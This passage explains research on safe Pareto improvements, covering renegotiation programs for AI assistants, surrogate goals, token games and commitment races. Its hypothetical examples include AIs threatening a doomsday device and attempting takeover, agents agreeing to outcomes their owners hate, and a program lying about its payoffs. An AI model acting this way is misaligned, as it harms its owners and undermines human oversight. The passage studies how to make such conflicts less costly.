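with certainty. To show this, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does. They also assume that representatives play two games alike if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. The countries don't need to know how likely a war is, whereas Maskin and Tirole's parties need a probability for every set of payoffs. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to anyone who has to choose between two games without knowing how people will play either of them.

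An agent can sometimes make such a change alone by adopting a *surrogate goal*. Suppose it comes to care slightly more about preventing people from burning their own money than about preventing the harm they would otherwise threaten. An extortionist then does better by threatening to burn money, and if the agent refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat, the agent's owner is not harmed. This is one of the main examples in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

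### A renegotiation step by step

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked when each player would choose to make a conflict less costly without first agreeing on how. In their example, two AI assistants have to find a time for a meeting. Suppose they work for Ann and Ben, who value the possible days as follows:

| | Ann | Ben |
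|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 1 |
| Friday | 1 | 3 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The assistants can fail to agree even if they can read each other's code. Ann may think Ben's program will probably give in to a program that always insists on Monday, but insist on Friday against any other. Her best choice is then to submit a program that always insists on Monday. If Ben reasons the same way about Friday, the programs make incompatible demands and Ann and Ben each get 0.

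A *renegotiation program* contains such a demand as its default, along with an improvement to use if the defaults clash. It works like this:

1. Check whether the other program can also renegotiate. If it can't, follow the default.
2. Work out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If the defaults clash and both programs name the same improvement, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the default.

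Suppose both programs name a coin toss between Monday and Friday. The defaults would lead to (0, 0), so the programs renegotiate and toss the coin, which gives each person an expected payoff of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. But if Ann's program names the coin toss and Ben's names Wednesday, Ann and Ben still get (0, 0).

In a more flexible version, each program has a set of acceptable improvements. A selection rule then picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome in the overlap beats for both sides:

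| Ann's set | Ben's set | Overlap | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, coin toss, Wednesday | Friday, coin toss, Wednesday | Coin toss, Wednesday | 2, 2 |
| Monday, Wednesday | Friday, coin toss, Wednesday | Wednesday | 1, 1 |
| Monday | Friday | None | 0, 0 |

The programs must use the same selection rule, but Ann and Ben have little reason to argue over which rule, because either can offset an unfavourable one by choosing a different set.

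A larger set can also leave a player worse off. Suppose Ann's program could have got Ben's to accept a 60% chance of Monday and a 40% chance of no meeting, which is worth 1.8 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben. If Ann's set also includes Wednesday, the selection rule may pick Wednesday instead, leaving her with 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each set depend on the other program, so that Ann can offer Wednesday only when she would otherwise do worse.

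### What each side is guaranteed

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees them at least the lowest payoff they would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. Here these outcomes are Monday, Friday and any lottery between them, so Ann and Ben are each sure of at least 1, the payoff from giving in completely. The (2, 2) from the coin toss is possible but not guaranteed.

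The guarantee stops there because a further concession could encourage the other side to hold out. Ben gets 1 from either Monday or Wednesday, so Ann's willingness to fall back on Wednesday gives him no reason to refuse Monday. The coin toss gives him 2, so he would have a reason to refuse Monday if he knew that Ann would settle for the toss. She may therefore prefer to leave it out of her set.

This guarantee would not solve the hold-up problem. In the original example, one Pareto-optimal outcome gives the buyer the entire 10 that the seller's investment added, so the seller's guaranteed minimum is 0, which is what the seller would get with no deal. The guarantee helps only when conflict would be worse than surrender, as war can be.

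The proof also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, read each other's code exactly and submit their programs at the same time. Each player must be certain that the others won't punish a willingness to renegotiate, and must choose to offer more improvements whenever this doesn't make it worse off. An agent built on a language model is not a short program that others can read, though it might act through a subagent with instructions they can audit. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the fact, which is closer to how a court treats a contract.

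A problem has since emerged with the assumption about punishment. DiGiovanni now thinks that the version with sets needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally. If Ann's program will accept Wednesday no matter how Ben's program bargains, Ben has little to lose by removing the coin toss from his set. The obvious remedy is to offer Wednesday only to programs that don't bargain harder because of the offer, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that this works.

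### Does expecting renegotiation raise demands?

Renegotiation weakens incentives in hold-up models partly because the parties can bargain away the penalties that were meant to deter bad behaviour. A less costly conflict could likewise encourage players to demand more. Consider a game of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve they get 3 each. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares with probability 1/6. Now suppose that a renegotiation clause reduces the loss from a crash to 2 and changes nothing else:

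| | Chance that each driver dares | Chance of a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1/6 | 2.8% | 2.67 |
| Only the crash improves | 2/5 | 16% | 2.20 |
| Every outcome improves in proportion | 1/6 | 2.8% | 3.83 |

The drivers dare so much more often that the milder crash leaves both of them worse off on average.

The last row is an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld. They replace each payoff *v* with ½ × *v* + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 5 stays the same. This only changes the scale of the payoffs, so neither driver has a reason to dare more. To get the new payoffs, the drivers play a *token game*. They write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, having committed to real actions and payments for each pair of words. One driver can also concede, which gives the other 8 and the conceding driver nothing, so no driver would concede without being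 paid. If that driver writes "swerve" and the other writes "dare", the first concedes and the other pays them 3, which leaves the conceding driver with 3 and the other with 5.

Renegotiation programs don't rescale every outcome. DiGiovanni first answers that the procedure itself leaves demands unchanged. Suppose one AI demands half the control over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both AIs try to take over without setting off the device.

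However, DiGiovanni accepts that agents may choose higher demands from the start because they expect a milder conflict, and compares this to *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Others may then refuse to take part. They might want an agent to meet one of these conditions:

- *Participation independence*: the agent demands the same as it would if the other side had not taken part.
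- *Foreknowledge independence*: the agent demands the same as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets participation independence. It fails foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of renegotiation. When agents submit their programs at the same time, neither can react to the other's participation, so participation independence holds automatically. The drivers who dare with probability 2/5 could also meet participation independence, so this condition does not prevent higher demands. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition agents should require.

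Another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes leaves a clash as bad for the drivers as before. In the original game of Chicken, without the option to concede, the drivers agree never to actually crash. They always choose an outcome with a total payoff of 6 and divide it according to what they wrote. If both wrote "dare", they also pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves them with −9 each. An outsider who expects this to happen once in 36 games would pay up to 24 ÷ 36 = ⅔ in advance for the right to the 24, so each driver gains up to ⅓ whatever happens. In Maskin's mechanism, the buyer and seller could cancel a payment to an outsider and share the money. Here the outsider has paid for the right to the money, so the drivers need the outsider's consent to cancel the payment.

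Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments in token games made improvements substantially more common and larger. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, because they could then disagree about how to share the gains.

### Outcomes nobody had thought of

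Ann's and Ben's programs refer to days that both knew about from the start. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players know all the payoffs, which excludes outcomes that nobody had conceived of. Their method could extend to some surprises if the programs stated acceptable improvements in payoffs, much as Maskin and Tirole's number-based contracts do. Suppose a burst pipe closes the meeting room all week, and someone suggests a video call that is worth 2.5 to each of them. A program that lists days cannot accept the call, but one that accepts "anything worth at least 2 to each side" can.

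For this to work, someone has to think of the video call and propose it while the programs are still running. The programs also need to know what the call is worth to each side, and Ben's program might claim it is worth only 0.5 to him in order to get something better. Announcements and challenges could expose the lie if Ann's side knew the true value. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that programs could also handle private information by disclosing it conditionally, but leave this to future work.

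A surprise can also change the value of familiar outcomes. If a clash would now give each side a payoff of −50, a program that requires at least 2 would reject an alternative that gives each side −10. A rule that accepts anything both sides prefer to the clash would adapt to the new payoffs, but it might encourage aggressive demands. Ann's program could limit this by accepting only improvements that leave Ben no better off than if he had given in, calculated with the new payoffs. Even then, both agents could agree to something their owners hate if the agents' payoffs leave out what the owners care about, as the box-carrying robot's reward left out the vase.

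Safety rules can have gaps too. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs has killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI cannot adopt a surrogate goal that would make further conflict less destructive. The developers could have added an exception for surrogate goals when consulting a human is impossible, but only if they had thought of this case. DiGiovanni hopes to collect such scenarios into a checklist for developers and AI systems. DiGiovanni also found that the models of early 2026 mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements.

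### Commitments that agents can take back

Agents can also avoid some clashes by waiting before they bind themselves. Suppose two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until it is too late to change its own. *Boomerang*, a protocol for such commitment races, requires a delay during which commitments are not yet binding. At the end of the delay, each agent either makes its commitment binding or withdraws it, and this choice can depend on what the others have already decided. For example, one AI could confirm its 60% demand only if the other has withdrawn its own.

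The delay gives agents time to notice a clash or think of something they had missed. But DiGiovanni points out that if an agent will drop its demand on seeing an incompatible one, others can exploit it by demanding a lot. The agent may therefore prefer a commitment it can't revoke, and the protocol helps little if agents can make such commitments outside it. A renegotiation program avoids this kind of exploitation by keeping the original demand and changing only what happens after a clash.

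*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) originally gave a more optimistic answer. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster. The two AGIs in *The Commitment Races problem* had such an overlap when they demanded a total of 11.25 units out of 10.

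Waiting can also make good deals impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements benefit everyone only while the parties share the same uncertainty about the future. Suppose two AI developers each have a 50% chance of ending up with 100 while the other gets nothing, and both would rather have 50 for certain. They would agree to share now, but the winner would refuse once the result was known. If either could withdraw during a long delay, whoever got good news first would do so. The developers can prevent this by binding themselves now and allowing later changes only if both consent. The winner then can't refuse to share, but the developers can still replace terms that turn out to hurt them both.
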